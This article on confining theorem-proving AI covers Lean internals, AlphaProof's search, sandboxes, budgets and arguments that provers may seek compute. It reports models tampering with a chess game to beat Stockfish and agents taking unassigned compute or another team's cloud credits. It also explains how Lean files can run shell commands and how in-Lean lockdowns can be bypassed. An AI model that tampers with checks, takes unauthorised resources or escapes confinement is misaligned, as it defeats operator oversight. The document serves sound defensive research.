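# Sandboxes, fixed compute budgets and restricted tools for mathematical AI

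## What a proof system is and what would make it inert

A prover is an AI system that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Some provers are specialised search programs, and others are general-purpose language models applied to mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof without help from the system that found it, so mathematicians can use a prover's results without trusting the prover. People disagree about whether the prover itself is safe to run. Some think a machine that only proves theorems is harmless, while others think any strong optimiser has reason to acquire more computing power and wider access, whatever its task. Some engineering measures can be used whichever view is right. They control which tools the prover has, where it runs, what may leave that environment, how much it may compute and what it may remember.

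### From source file to kernel

A proof assistant is software in which people and programs write statements and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Rocq and Isabelle are examples. Lean, which dates from 2013, has won a wider following than any other, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A complete Lean theorem can take two lines:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
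  intro h; exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then "Q and P" holds. The second line proves it with two tactics, which are small programs that move a proof forward. The tactic `intro h` assumes "P and Q" and labels it h, which leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The tactic `exact` then closes the goal by supplying the right half of h followed by the left half.

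Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the reference manual, describes how Lean processes such a file. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macro expansion rewrites shorthand into more basic syntax. Most of the work happens in the next stage, elaboration, where Lean runs the tactics and uses them to build a proof term, a single object that contains the whole argument. For the theorem above, the term is `fun P Q h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that takes any proof of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P".

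The term then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 3 as an object of type "integer". Checking a proof therefore comes down to checking a type. Suppose a faulty tactic had produced the two halves in the wrong order. The kernel would find a proof of P where the type demands a proof of Q, and would reject the term. Tactics can be large, clever and full of bugs without putting a false theorem into circulation, because everything they build has to pass this one check. (A last stage, compilation, turns Lean code into programs that can run, and the validity of an ordinary proof does not depend on it.)

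Lean processes a file one command at a time, parsing and elaborating each before it reads the next, and an earlier command can add notation that changes how Lean parses a later one. A command can also run arbitrary computations during elaboration, so a Lean file is itself a program.

Lean's kernel checks only whether a theorem has a valid proof. Lean's manual treats what the theorem means as a separate question. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, a prover may prove the mistranslation, and the kernel will accept it. The kernel also doesn't check how the proof was produced. It accepts a valid proof whether finding it took ten seconds on a laptop or a month on stolen servers.

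Most Lean proofs draw on existing results in Mathlib, a community-built library of formal mathematics. Rothgang (2026) reported in *Introduction to Mathlib* that it contained 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, written by 770 contributors, with 28 maintainers who decide what goes in. Its builders keep it as one library because any part of mathematics may turn out to be useful to any other. A prover can cite any result in Mathlib without proving it, but a prover with a correct argument can still fail if the argument rests on a textbook result that nobody has yet formalised.

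### Search programs and general-purpose agents

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the best-documented search program. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current proof state (the hypotheses and the remaining goals, printed as text) and outputs a handful of tactics worth trying and an estimate of how many steps remain. Lean tries each tactic. The program discards those that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and adds the rest to a tree of partial proofs.

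To decide where to look next, the program starts from the root of the tree and at each state s follows the tactic a with the highest score. Leaving out a temperature setting, the score is

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Q is higher when fewer steps are likely to be needed after that tactic, and π is the probability the network gave it. N(s) counts the visits to all tactics from that state, N(s,a) counts the visits to this one, and c(s) sets the weight given to exploration. The second term favours tactics that the network rated highly and the search has seldom tried. When a tactic splits a goal into several, all of them must be proved, and the search favours the one that looks hardest. An attempt ends when the search finds a proof or a disproof, or runs out of its allotted search steps.

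A tactic in AlphaProof is a string of text. Hubert and colleagues describe the space of possible tactics as open-ended, which is why the program samples from it, whereas a chess program picks from a finite list of legal moves. Some provers do have a finite set of steps, and *Nazrin* (2026) builds one from "atomic" tactics that always leave a finite number of choices. AlphaProof instead limits how the network interacts with Lean. Whatever text the network produces goes to Lean as a tactic, and Lean returns either a new proof state or a failure.

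The other kind of prover is a general-purpose language model that works roughly as a programmer does, writing a file, running Lean on it, reading the error messages and trying again. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the approach to COPRA, a system that gave GPT-4 feedback from the proof environment and a way to look up lemmas. Models have since been given more tools. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 formal conjectures drawn from open problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model had a command shell, a text editor, a to-do list and persistent memory, and could delegate work to copies of itself. Its container (a walled-off software environment) held Lean, Mathlib, Python, a computer algebra system and the source text of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no network connection. Each attempt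 could run until it had spent $300 or 72 hours of working time. Under those limits, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, after 15 and 16 hours of work, and the other four models settled none.

For confinement, the important difference between AlphaProof and an agent is what chooses the next action. AlphaProof runs a loop that engineers wrote in advance, and the network supplies Lean tactics at one fixed point in it. An engineer can work out what a run could access by reading the loop and checking what a Lean tactic can do. In an agent, the model decides which program to run next, and a shell can run any program in the container. Reading the loop then helps very little, so the engineer has to inspect what is installed in the container, what it connects to and how well it is isolated.

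Search programs are still being built. *NanoProof* (2026) is an open system whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. *Reap* (2026) moves the entire search loop inside Lean, though Lean still has to call an outside neural network for tactic suggestions. The two kinds can also be combined. *Aristotle* (2025) has a search component that tries to fill gaps in a block of Lean code, and its designers consider that component suitable for use inside a larger reasoning process. A combined system has all the affordances of its outermost part, so an agent with a shell can still do everything the shell allows, even if one of the programs it calls is a modest tree search.

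### The meaning of "inert"

Call a run of a prover inert if it passes three tests:

- It affects nothing outside its environment except through its permitted output.
- It takes no resources beyond its allotment.
- It leaves nothing behind for later runs.

A network request, a message to a person or a change to a file on the host machine fails the first test. A scratch file inside a container that the operators will delete does no harm. In the second test, resources include processor time, memory, tokens and money. A forgotten background process that keeps running past the deadline fails this test even if it computes nothing of interest. In the third test, the things left behind might be notes, saved lemmas, an altered copy of Mathlib or changes to the model's own weights.

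The definition doesn't depend on motives. A clumsy script can violate it just as a deliberate scheme can, and a model with a strong disposition to acquire computing power would still be inert if it never got any. Inertness is therefore a property of a prover together with its environment, so the same model may be inert in one container and far from inert in another.

The tests also depend on someone specifying what output is permitted, how large the allotment is, and where one run ends and the next begins. That last boundary is less obvious than it seems. For its hardest problems, AlphaProof uses what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. It generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, attempts them, and trains a specialist copy of its network on the successes. This took two to three days for each of the three Olympiad proofs. If every attempt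 at a variant counts as a run, AlphaProof fails the third test because it is designed to learn from one attempt to the next. If the whole job counts as one run, it can pass, provided the operators delete the specialist copy afterwards.

An inert run may still have large consequences, because the first test exempts the permitted output, and people can read a proof and act on it.

### Restricting the environment or training the model

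Developers can restrict a model through its training or its environment. A training-level restriction changes the model, using rewards or examples to make it less disposed to seek things its task does not need. An environment-level restriction leaves the model unchanged and limits which actions it can take or what those actions can achieve.

AlphaProof has both a learned disposition and an enforced limit. During training, each tactic reduces the reward by one point, so the network learns to favour short proofs. This preference may be stronger or weaker on an unfamiliar problem. The search, however, stops when it runs out of steps, whatever the network would have suggested next. The agents in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark show the same contrast. A tool reports the remaining budget and a model may pace itself accordingly, but the attempt ends at the limit even if the model ignores the reports.

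Developers who rely on training have to infer from a model's behaviour in tests how it will behave elsewhere, and a model may behave well in every test for reasons that do not apply outside them. They can check restrictions on the environment by inspecting configuration files and code, which is ordinary engineering and does not require a theory of the model's goals. This seems to be a real advantage, and it is the main attraction of environment-level restrictions.

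Sandboxes and similar restrictions have their own weak points. Every guarantee depends on a trusted base, the software and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. That base includes container software and operating systems, which have bugs, and a prover good enough to find deep proofs may also be good at finding those bugs. The protection also applies only while the model is confined. If a company confines a model while it proves theorems and then sells the same model as an office assistant with access to email, the second use is unprotected. A developer can use both approaches, and for a general-purpose model it would be odd to use only one.

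### Five restrictions, and why engineers built them

There are five kinds of environment-level restriction on provers. Restricting the tools limits what a prover can do, for instance by letting it submit proof steps but not run commands. Isolation puts the prover in a sealed environment with no network and, in the strictest form (hermetic execution), no input that the operators have not declared. Checked output means that a separate program, the checker, runs where the prover cannot reach it and examines every submission before anyone relies on it. A budget caps the tokens, money, time or search steps of one attempt, and a meter stops the run at the cap. Clearing memory resets the environment after each episode (one attempt at one problem), so that the next starts from the same clean state. The first three mostly help a system pass the first test of inertness, the budget helps with the second,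 and clearing memory helps with the third.

Most systems with these restrictions use them to keep tests fair and prevent cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom fix and publish their budget because reports of AI successes in mathematics often leave out the cost and the number of failures, which makes models impossible to compare. They put the agent and the checker in separate containers so that the agent cannot tamper with the verdict. The checker they use, Lean's *Comparator*, was first built to support the AIMO contests in mathematical AI and trustworthy evaluation on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. AlphaProof, by contrast, limited the time for each tactic and the size of numbers to keep Lean from stalling or crashing under the load of training.

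The clearest reference to safety is in Lean's manual, which lists "unaligned AI", along with proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions, as a reason to use the strictest available check. But the danger it describes is a hostile proof file, which might mislead its reader or damage the computer that builds it. The manual doesn't cover what the prover did before handing over the file.

Using these restrictions as a safety measure needs a separate argument. A benchmark succeeds if its score is right. Adamczewski and Bloom can let an agent rewrite its own copy of Mathlib because only the agent's Lean source is passed out of the container and the checker works from a clean copy. Inertness depends on what else the agent did with a shell over as much as 72 hours, and on whether anything left by a route the checker never examines. If a signal leaked out of the container, the benchmark's results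 would still be valid, but the run would have failed the first test.

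## Why a theorem prover might seek more compute or access

A prover can fail the tests of inertness by accident, but it might also fail them because more computing power or a way out of its container would help it prove theorems. The best-known argument for expecting this second kind of failure is about chess.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot could do harm. Unless its builders take special care, he argues, it will resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines and copy itself onto them, and gather resources regardless of the danger to people.

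A theorem prover might seek more compute or access even if its builders did not program it to. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, derives this behavior from the definition of an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. Omohundro adds that it makes no difference whether the system consists of neural networks, genetic algorithms or theorem provers.

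A system that can modify itself has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and never end up better off. In the limit, the system behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. A chess robot wins no games while it is unplugged, so that outcome has very low utility and the robot acts to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces this part of the argument to a single conditional that a nine-year-old could explain.

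*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies the same reasoning to resources. The robot needs processors to run its algorithms, and it could use money to pay for chess books and tutors. It could get the processors by breaking into computers and the money by robbing banks, and a utility function that counts only chess games gives no weight to the harm.

In the talk, Omohundro also considers putting operating-system barriers around a system's code to stop it from modifying itself, but he expects a sufficiently intelligent system to try to get around them. He would rather accept that such systems will improve themselves and design their goals with great care.

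*AI prediction case study 5* identifies some assumptions in this argument. One is that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. Another is that AIs will share the human appetite for self-improvement, which Omohundro cites as evidence. Many people lack that appetite, and his paper doesn't show why AIs would be unlike them. The opening definition matters more for a theorem prover, because it describes a system that acts in the world, and it isn't obvious that a chess program or a tactic search does.

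### From the Riemann hypothesis to a general thesis

In a mathematical version of the story, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved when the story began to circulate. The AI looks for more computing power and ends up turning the Earth into computers. People usually attribute the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, extends the destruction to the whole solar system and names Minsky only as a possible source of the idea. The mathematical version is a better argument than the bank robbery because compute is the one resource that plainly helps a proof search.

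In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the general argument, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His candidates include self-preservation, better reasoning and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no urge to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them serves nearly every goal they might have.

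Bostrom's example of a harmless-looking goal is calculating the decimals of pi, a task that never ends. Proving a theorem is a finite goal, but a prover could still keep using compute after finding a proof by rerunning the kernel to check it. Bostrom gives a similar example of an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was meant to make and could go on using resources to check that there really are 32. But this applies only if the agent has nothing better to do and checking has no relevant downside, and almost any downside would outweigh the benefit of a tenth check. Bostrom also allows that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them.

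A theorem prover's reason to seek more compute or access also depends on the scale of its goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a machine that fetches coffee has reason to survive only until the coffee arrives, and only a broad goal produces large subgoals. Proving one theorem by a deadline is more like fetching coffee than like computing the digits of pi, which never ends. Without a deadline, a prover that can't find a proof has reason to keep collecting compute indefinitely.

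*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, formalizes the thesis. The power of a situation is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In a wide class of environments, the best policy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards high-power situations. The theorem takes the available actions as given, so it doesn't show whether a particular prover has an action that gets it more processors. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that power is a convergent goal but proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. In many situations, the thesis therefore doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

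### A search that contains only formal moves

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) replies that a chess program searches a space its designers defined, the game of chess, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would help it search that space better, but it could never decide to acquire processors, because the only actions it can choose are chess moves. The same is true of a theorem prover that searches over proof tactics, since none of its tactics can obtain more compute.

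The post concedes that this protection ends if the search space includes actions beyond chess. Designers who give a chess program such actions should expect it to find the strategies Omohundro described. An agent with a shell can normally act beyond its assigned task, though the post treats giving a program that ability as begging the question.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online discussion, takes the reply further. A trained chess program doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes or look for more games to win, as something trying to win in the ordinary sense might. Training could not produce such behaviour because it never rewarded it. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, agreed that chess programs are safe, but on the grounds that they have so few possible outputs that someone could generate them all in advance and check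 each one. The employee guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are also safe, even under heavy optimisation, but insisted that this depends on the implementation.

Chess programs may be safe because they have few possible outputs or because their training is narrow. The first explanation doesn't extend to AlphaProof, whose tactics are open-ended, but the second mostly does.

### Leaks in the implementation

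The formal-moves reply describes an algorithm, but its implementation runs on a computer whose memory and processors other programs also use. Suppose a chess search grows its tree until memory runs out. The operating system closes another program to free memory, and the search continues with more memory and plays better. If the search learns from its results, training could reinforce that way of growing the tree. The search would have taken memory from another program without making an illegal move or having any concept of a computer.

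Several conditions must all hold for this to happen. The operating system has to close the other program and not the search, the improvement has to be large enough to distinguish from noise, and the part of the system that learns has to control how the search tree grows. A fixed memory cap prevents the first condition. Chess programs have also played above human level for decades without a known case of this.

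But simpler programs have done something similar. In a tic-tac-toe contest on an unbounded board, an evolutionary algorithm produced a player whose moves were all legal but made opposing programs run out of memory and forfeit.

A chess move only changes a board, but a Lean tactic is a program that can stall or crash Lean itself, so a tactic search is more likely to have side effects than a chess program. A side effect doesn't necessarily help the search, though. AlphaProof's limit is a number of search steps, so closing another program on the same computer would not give it any more steps. If a search instead has a deadline in hours, closing that program could help, because more processor time means more steps before the deadline.

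The formal-moves reply seems right that a search chooses between formal moves. But the reply is wrong that this definition settles whether a theorem prover might seek more compute or access, because the definition covers only the moves and not their effects on the machine.

### A model with three conditions

A small model makes the disagreement easier to handle. All its numbers are invented. A prover has a 30% chance of proving a theorem with its present compute and a 36% chance with more. Count a proof as 100 points and a failure as 0, and let taking the extra compute cost the equivalent of 1 point, perhaps in effort diverted from the proof. Carrying on as before is worth 30 points on average, and taking the compute is worth 36 − 1 = 35. The prover gains 5 points by taking it, provided that three conditions hold:

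- Availability: some action open to the prover would get it the compute.
- Representation: the prover can represent the effect of that action on its chance of success.
- Scoring: the prover's score depends on outcomes that the action changes.

Without availability, the prover can't get more compute, so its score stays at 30 whatever its dispositions. Without representation, it accounts for the one-point penalty but not the gain, so it compares 30 with 29 and doesn't take the extra compute. The comparison is the same without scoring. If only proofs found in the first thousand search steps count, extra processors just lower the score by a point.

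Representation here can mean as little as a learned link between an action and a better score. The tic-tac-toe player had no concept of memory, and selection preserved a habit that won games.

The strength of the incentive depends on the action's chance of working, the points lost by trying it, and the problem. If the prover gives the action a probability p of working, the expected gain is 6p − 1 points, which is positive once p exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. If trying loses only a tenth of a point, the threshold falls below 2%. On an easy theorem, where more compute raises the chance of success from 95% to 95.5%, the half-point gain is smaller than a 1-point loss from trying.

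Omohundro's definition assumes all three conditions. The formal-moves reply is that availability does not hold, though a leak can restore it without anyone noticing. *Chess bots do not have goals* denies that training scores anything beyond the board. A search program trained only on mathematics may become very good at planning proofs, but theorems contain little information about the machine it runs on. A general-purpose language model has read a great deal about computers, so an agent built on one almost certainly meets the representation condition. Any argument that such an agent won't seek more compute or access therefore has to rest on the other two conditions.

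### What language models have done when a shortcut was available

In a Palisade Research study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any of them. According to Morris's *Sore loser* (2025), the models played black and had shell access to enter their moves. They also had a reasoning scratchpad that the researchers could read.

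The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model in January and February 2025, and TIME reported the rates. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by tampering with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after hints from the researchers, and the newer o1 and o3-mini did not try at all. These figures are approximate. The rate for o1-preview was higher in preliminary tests and may have fallen because OpenAI tightened its guardrails. R1 had less thinking time because its service was overloaded.

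In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López reports the biologist Carl Bergstrom's objection that the models were given a task and solved it with the moves available to them, so calling this cheating treats them as people. López thinks it more likely that nobody had properly told them to keep to legal moves. The objection counts against reading the study as evidence of bad character, but the lesson for confinement still holds. The separation between player and game failed because the shell used to submit moves also gave access to the game itself. A conventional engine limited to legal moves could not have done this, however badly it was losing.

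Chess against Stockfish is an extreme case because the honest route offered almost no chance of success. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied that chance. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

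Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When policy permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Both results fit the model, in which an agent acts on the difference an action makes. The model fits less well with a third result, that telling the agents success was critical had no effect, because agents should accept the same downside more readily when success is more valuable.

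In one task, the agent had to submit a training job before a deadline and could have used an account with greater access to processors that nobody had assigned to it. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. Moving another team's cloud credits without approval was among the more common shortcuts. So current agents sometimes take resources they aren't authorized to use, but in ordinary working conditions they rarely do so, and usually only after trying the official route.

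In one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, power-seeking reasoning became less common after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers, as in mathematics and coding. Such training might be expected to strengthen the tendency, since it rewards only success. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the model the same 76 prompts about matters such as shutdown and deception at each of 16 stages of training, and a second model judged whether the answers showed power-seeking reasoning. The share that did was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences. During the reinforcement learning, which came last, the share peaked early at 46.1% and ended at 11.8%.

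Most of the rise came before the checkable rewards began, and the peak is uncertain because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers there. The later fall is better supported, and a larger model in the same family also ended lower than it began. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a correct answer in mathematics gives little direct incentive to acquire resources. If so, the scoring condition is weak during training. However, their prompts test what a model writes, and an agent with a shell and a hard theorem could behave differently.

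### Which condition each restriction removes

The five environment-level restrictions act on different conditions, and each leaves something over.

| Restriction | Condition it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools | Availability of any action without a tool | Side effects of the permitted tools |
| Isolation | Availability of outside machines and services | Resources inside the environment |
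| Checked output | Scoring of false proofs and altered verdicts | The advantage of more compute for finding real proofs |
| Budget with an outside meter | Availability of compute beyond the cap | Freedom to use everything below the cap |
| Clearing memory | Scoring of gains in later episodes | Gains within the current episode |

Checking a prover's output does not remove its incentive to seek more compute. Suppose a prover could score 100 points every time by altering the verdict. A checker it cannot tamper with brings its score back to 30. But with more compute it would still genuinely succeed on 36% of attempts, so the original 5-point incentive remains. Only a fixed compute budget, or removing the actions that could get it more compute, addresses that incentive.

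Clearing memory matters when the prover could otherwise keep an advantage. If the prover lost 10 points by taking the extra compute, doing so would not be worthwhile for a single theorem, where the gain is 6. If it could keep the compute for ten theorems, it would gain 60 points, far more than it lost. Resetting the environment after each episode limits the gain to 6 points again, which is less than the 10 lost.

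No restriction in the table reliably removes representation. Operators can keep details of the host machine out of the container, but a language model can guess many of them.

The same numbers can illustrate Omohundro's warning about barriers. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of getting through a barrier to the extra compute, its expected gain from trying is 6 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.2 points, so the barrier doesn't remove the incentive. At one in ten, the expected gain is −0.4 points, and trying is no longer worthwhile. An agent with a shell can look for many ways through, and each one adds a small chance of success. A tactic search that can only submit proof steps has much less to try.

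## Which tools the prover is given

A prover's interface is the first limit on what it can try. The narrowest interfaces check a list of proof steps and return the result. The widest give the prover a shell, a library of papers, live web search and copies of itself to delegate to. Each added tool increases what the prover can affect, but some help it prove surprisingly few additional theorems.

### Proofs as data

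Metamath, a proof system much simpler than Lean, has one of the narrowest interfaces. A Metamath proof is a list of labels, each naming a hypothesis, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The checker reads the list from left to right and keeps a stack of expressions. When it reaches a hypothesis, it puts it on top. When it reaches an axiom or theorem, it takes off the expressions required, confirms that they fit, and puts the conclusion in their place. For instance, if "P" and "P implies Q" are on top when the checker reaches the label for modus ponens, it replaces them with "Q". The proof is valid if only the theorem remains at the end.

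The list contains no code for the checker to run. Unless the checker has a bug, a prover that submits such a list can affect only the verdict and the time and memory that checking takes. A complete Metamath checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so one person can read all of it.

Lean also has a data format for proofs. lean4export writes elaborated proofs as plain text, which a kernel can check without running any tactics, and this protects the machine that does the checking. But most provers write tactics, so some machine has to elaborate their files before export, and the format does not protect that machine.

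Lean stores elaborated files in a binary format. According to Lean's manual, one of its checking tools reads these files without validating them, so it is vulnerable to deliberately malformed ones. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) describe a kernel bug, since fixed, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, including false ones. A kernel bug like this can make the verdict wrong, but it doesn't by itself give the prover access to files or the network.

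### One tactic at a time

In the next interface up, which AlphaProof uses, the prover sends Lean one tactic at a time. *NanoProof* does this through a component called LeanTree. LeanTree can run on separate machines that the search program contacts over a network, so the neural network that picks tactics does not have to share a computer with Lean.

The prover usually isn't limited to a fixed list of harmless tactics. If it were, it could affect only the proof state and the load on the Lean machines. According to Lean's manual, tactics "can perform arbitrary actions when run", and Lean's syntax allows a tactic to contain its own code. An interface that forwards any text the prover writes therefore lets it do much more than explore a tree of proof states.

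AlphaProof was trained on mathematical proofs, so it was unlikely to produce anything stranger than ordinary proof steps. But the interface itself keeps a prover's output that narrow only if it offers a finite set of steps, such as Nazrin's atomic tactics.

### A Lean file is a program

Most current provers write whole Lean files. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's framework for building such provers. Its basic agent starts from a Lean file with a placeholder where the proof should go and markers around the parts the agent may change. A language model edits those parts with a search-and-replace tool, and Lean compiles the file after each turn. From this description, the agent seems able only to edit the marked parts and read Lean's output.

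The problem is that a command in a Lean file can make Lean run a program with side effects during elaboration. Lean's manual explains that a program that may have side effects normally has a special type, IO (for input and output), and that Lean's logic treats an operation such as reading a file as a constant whose workings it doesn't describe. This keeps side effects out of the mathematics but doesn't stop Lean from running the program.

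In *import Lean*, Zucker shows one Lean command that writes a text file and another that starts a shell and prints a greeting. Zucker warns that a mistake, with some help from an AI coding assistant, could delete the reader's hard drive. A Lean file that can start a shell can also start any program the shell can, including one that opens a network connection. So a prover given "nothing but the proof assistant" may have all the permissions of the user account that runs Lean, unless something outside Lean restricts them.

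Elaboration matters for inertness because it is the stage at which the prover's own code runs. Anyone who wants to confine a prover has to account for it, even though it lies outside the trusted base for validity. This is easy to miss because the kernel rechecks elaboration's output, which gives mathematicians good reason not to worry about it. When Nowak (2025) asked the Lean community about it in *Is elaboration part of trusted code?*, the first answer was a flat no.

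Searching the file for dangerous commands before Lean runs it would catch accidents and crude attempts. But it is a poor general defence because a Lean file can define its own notation, so a forbidden command can appear under a different name.

### The lockdown-mode debate

In June 2025 the Lean community discussed a proposal, *lockdown mode* (2025), that Lean should by default block access to the file system and the internet and prevent code from starting other processes. The proposer had in mind mathematicians who install libraries written by strangers, not AI. In a later version, each package might declare which permissions it needed.

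Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, replied that people could already get this by running Lean inside a sandbox such as landrun, a Linux tool. Jovan Gerbscheid thought built-in protection made sense because most users would never do that, although they might well run untrusted code. Arthur Paulino pointed out that build scripts in the programming language Rust can also do arbitrary damage, but the risk there is at least confined to one place, whereas in Lean it is spread across the code.

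The proposer had first hoped to enforce the limit within Lean, but Böving explained why this would fail. Even if Lean's runtime, which carries out IO operations, blocked every request to open a connection, a hostile user could write C code and build it into a tactic that Lean compiles to machine code. When the tactic ran, the C code would request a connection directly from the operating system, bypassing the runtime. The operating system handles such requests whichever language they come from, so the limit should be enforced there. The only alternative Böving mentioned was very deep restrictions on Lake, Lean's build tool, which he thought unlikely for the foreseeable future.

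The proposer accepted this and found suitable mechanisms for both Linux and Windows. Markus Himmel then warned that Lean's development team already struggled at times to support its four main platforms, and that a feature with more platform-specific code would be hard to get accepted. The proposer then decided to pursue something else.

Böving's example involves a user who controls how Lean compiles a tactic. A prover that submits a single file to a fixed build has less control, so a lockdown mode inside Lean might still prevent most accidental side effects. But Lean would then be both running the prover's code and restricting it. Limits enforced by the operating system avoid that weakness and rarely interfere with proofs, because Lean seldom needs to do more than read its libraries and write its results.

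### Shells, libraries, web search and subagents

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives its provers a shell. In the basic set-up of *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026), the prover works in much the same container as the agents in Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős benchmark, but without the papers, subagents or persistent memory those agents have. It can run or alter any software in the container and leave processes running in the background.

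Giving the prover a shell makes a large difference in practice, though it may add less in principle than it appears to, since a Lean file can also start processes. An agent with a shell routinely starts programs, whereas an agent that can only compile Lean files would have to write very unusual Lean to do so.

A shell also requires a different kind of protection. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a framework that supports agents with and without a shell. Without a shell, the framework checks the name of each tool the agent calls and the file paths it supplies. With a shell, those checks aren't enough, so an operating-system sandbox covers the agent and every process it starts, and a local proxy lets traffic reach only the company that runs the model. Even without a shell, compilation needs some further protection,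 because the path check controls which file the agent compiles but not what the file does as Lean elaborates it.

An offline library gives the prover more to read without letting it affect anything new. Operators can fix the library's contents before the run, so it can also be a declared input in the sense of hermetic execution.

Live search is different because each query sends text chosen by the prover to an outside search company. A run with live search therefore fails the first test of inertness unless the operators count queries as permitted output, and no proof checker examines that output. The same kind of tool can work on either side of the boundary. *Ax-Prover* (2025) gives its model Lean tools that can query external search engines. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) provides Loogle, a search tool for Mathlib, with the network switched off, so its agent can look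 up lemmas without sending queries outside.

Subagents have whatever tools their designer gives them, so adding more subagents does not necessarily widen access. In the most elaborate version of AlphaProof Nexus, prover subagents take earlier attempts from a shared database and try to improve them. They can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Other subagents, which use a cheaper model, compare attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty. Their rankings are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess, which influence which attempts the provers develop next. This process uses a lot of compute, but the provers' tools still only let them edit a proof, compile it and call AlphaProof.

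### How much Lean's feedback is worth

Experiments that remove tools one at a time show which ones the prover needs. Arnal and colleagues drew 341 tasks from advanced mathematics texts. For each task, an agent had to complete a formal proof, usually after building definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. The agents could edit files in their workspace, search Mathlib, try out fragments of Lean and build the whole project. They had no general shell or network access, and each task had a budget of $200. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the tasks under these conditions.

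Without any tools, the models did very badly. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3 when each had to answer in one go. With the full set of tools they solved 163 and 148. Arnal and colleagues then removed tools separately on a sample of 72 tasks:

| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
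| No trying of fragments | 36 | 45 |
| No Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| No building of the project | 24 | 39 |
| Neither fragments nor building | 1 | 4 |
| File editing only | 1 | 1 |

Losing Loogle hardly mattered, because the agents could still search the library's files as text. Losing both ways of running Lean was ruinous.

Running Lean on its own drafts is the one ability a prover can't do without, but it also lets the prover execute code, which makes the prover harder to confine. Since designers can't take Lean away, they could restrict the language the prover writes in, perhaps to a fixed set of tactics, or let it write ordinary Lean and confine the process that runs it. These experiments didn't test restricting the language, so they don't show how many fewer theorems the prover would prove that way.

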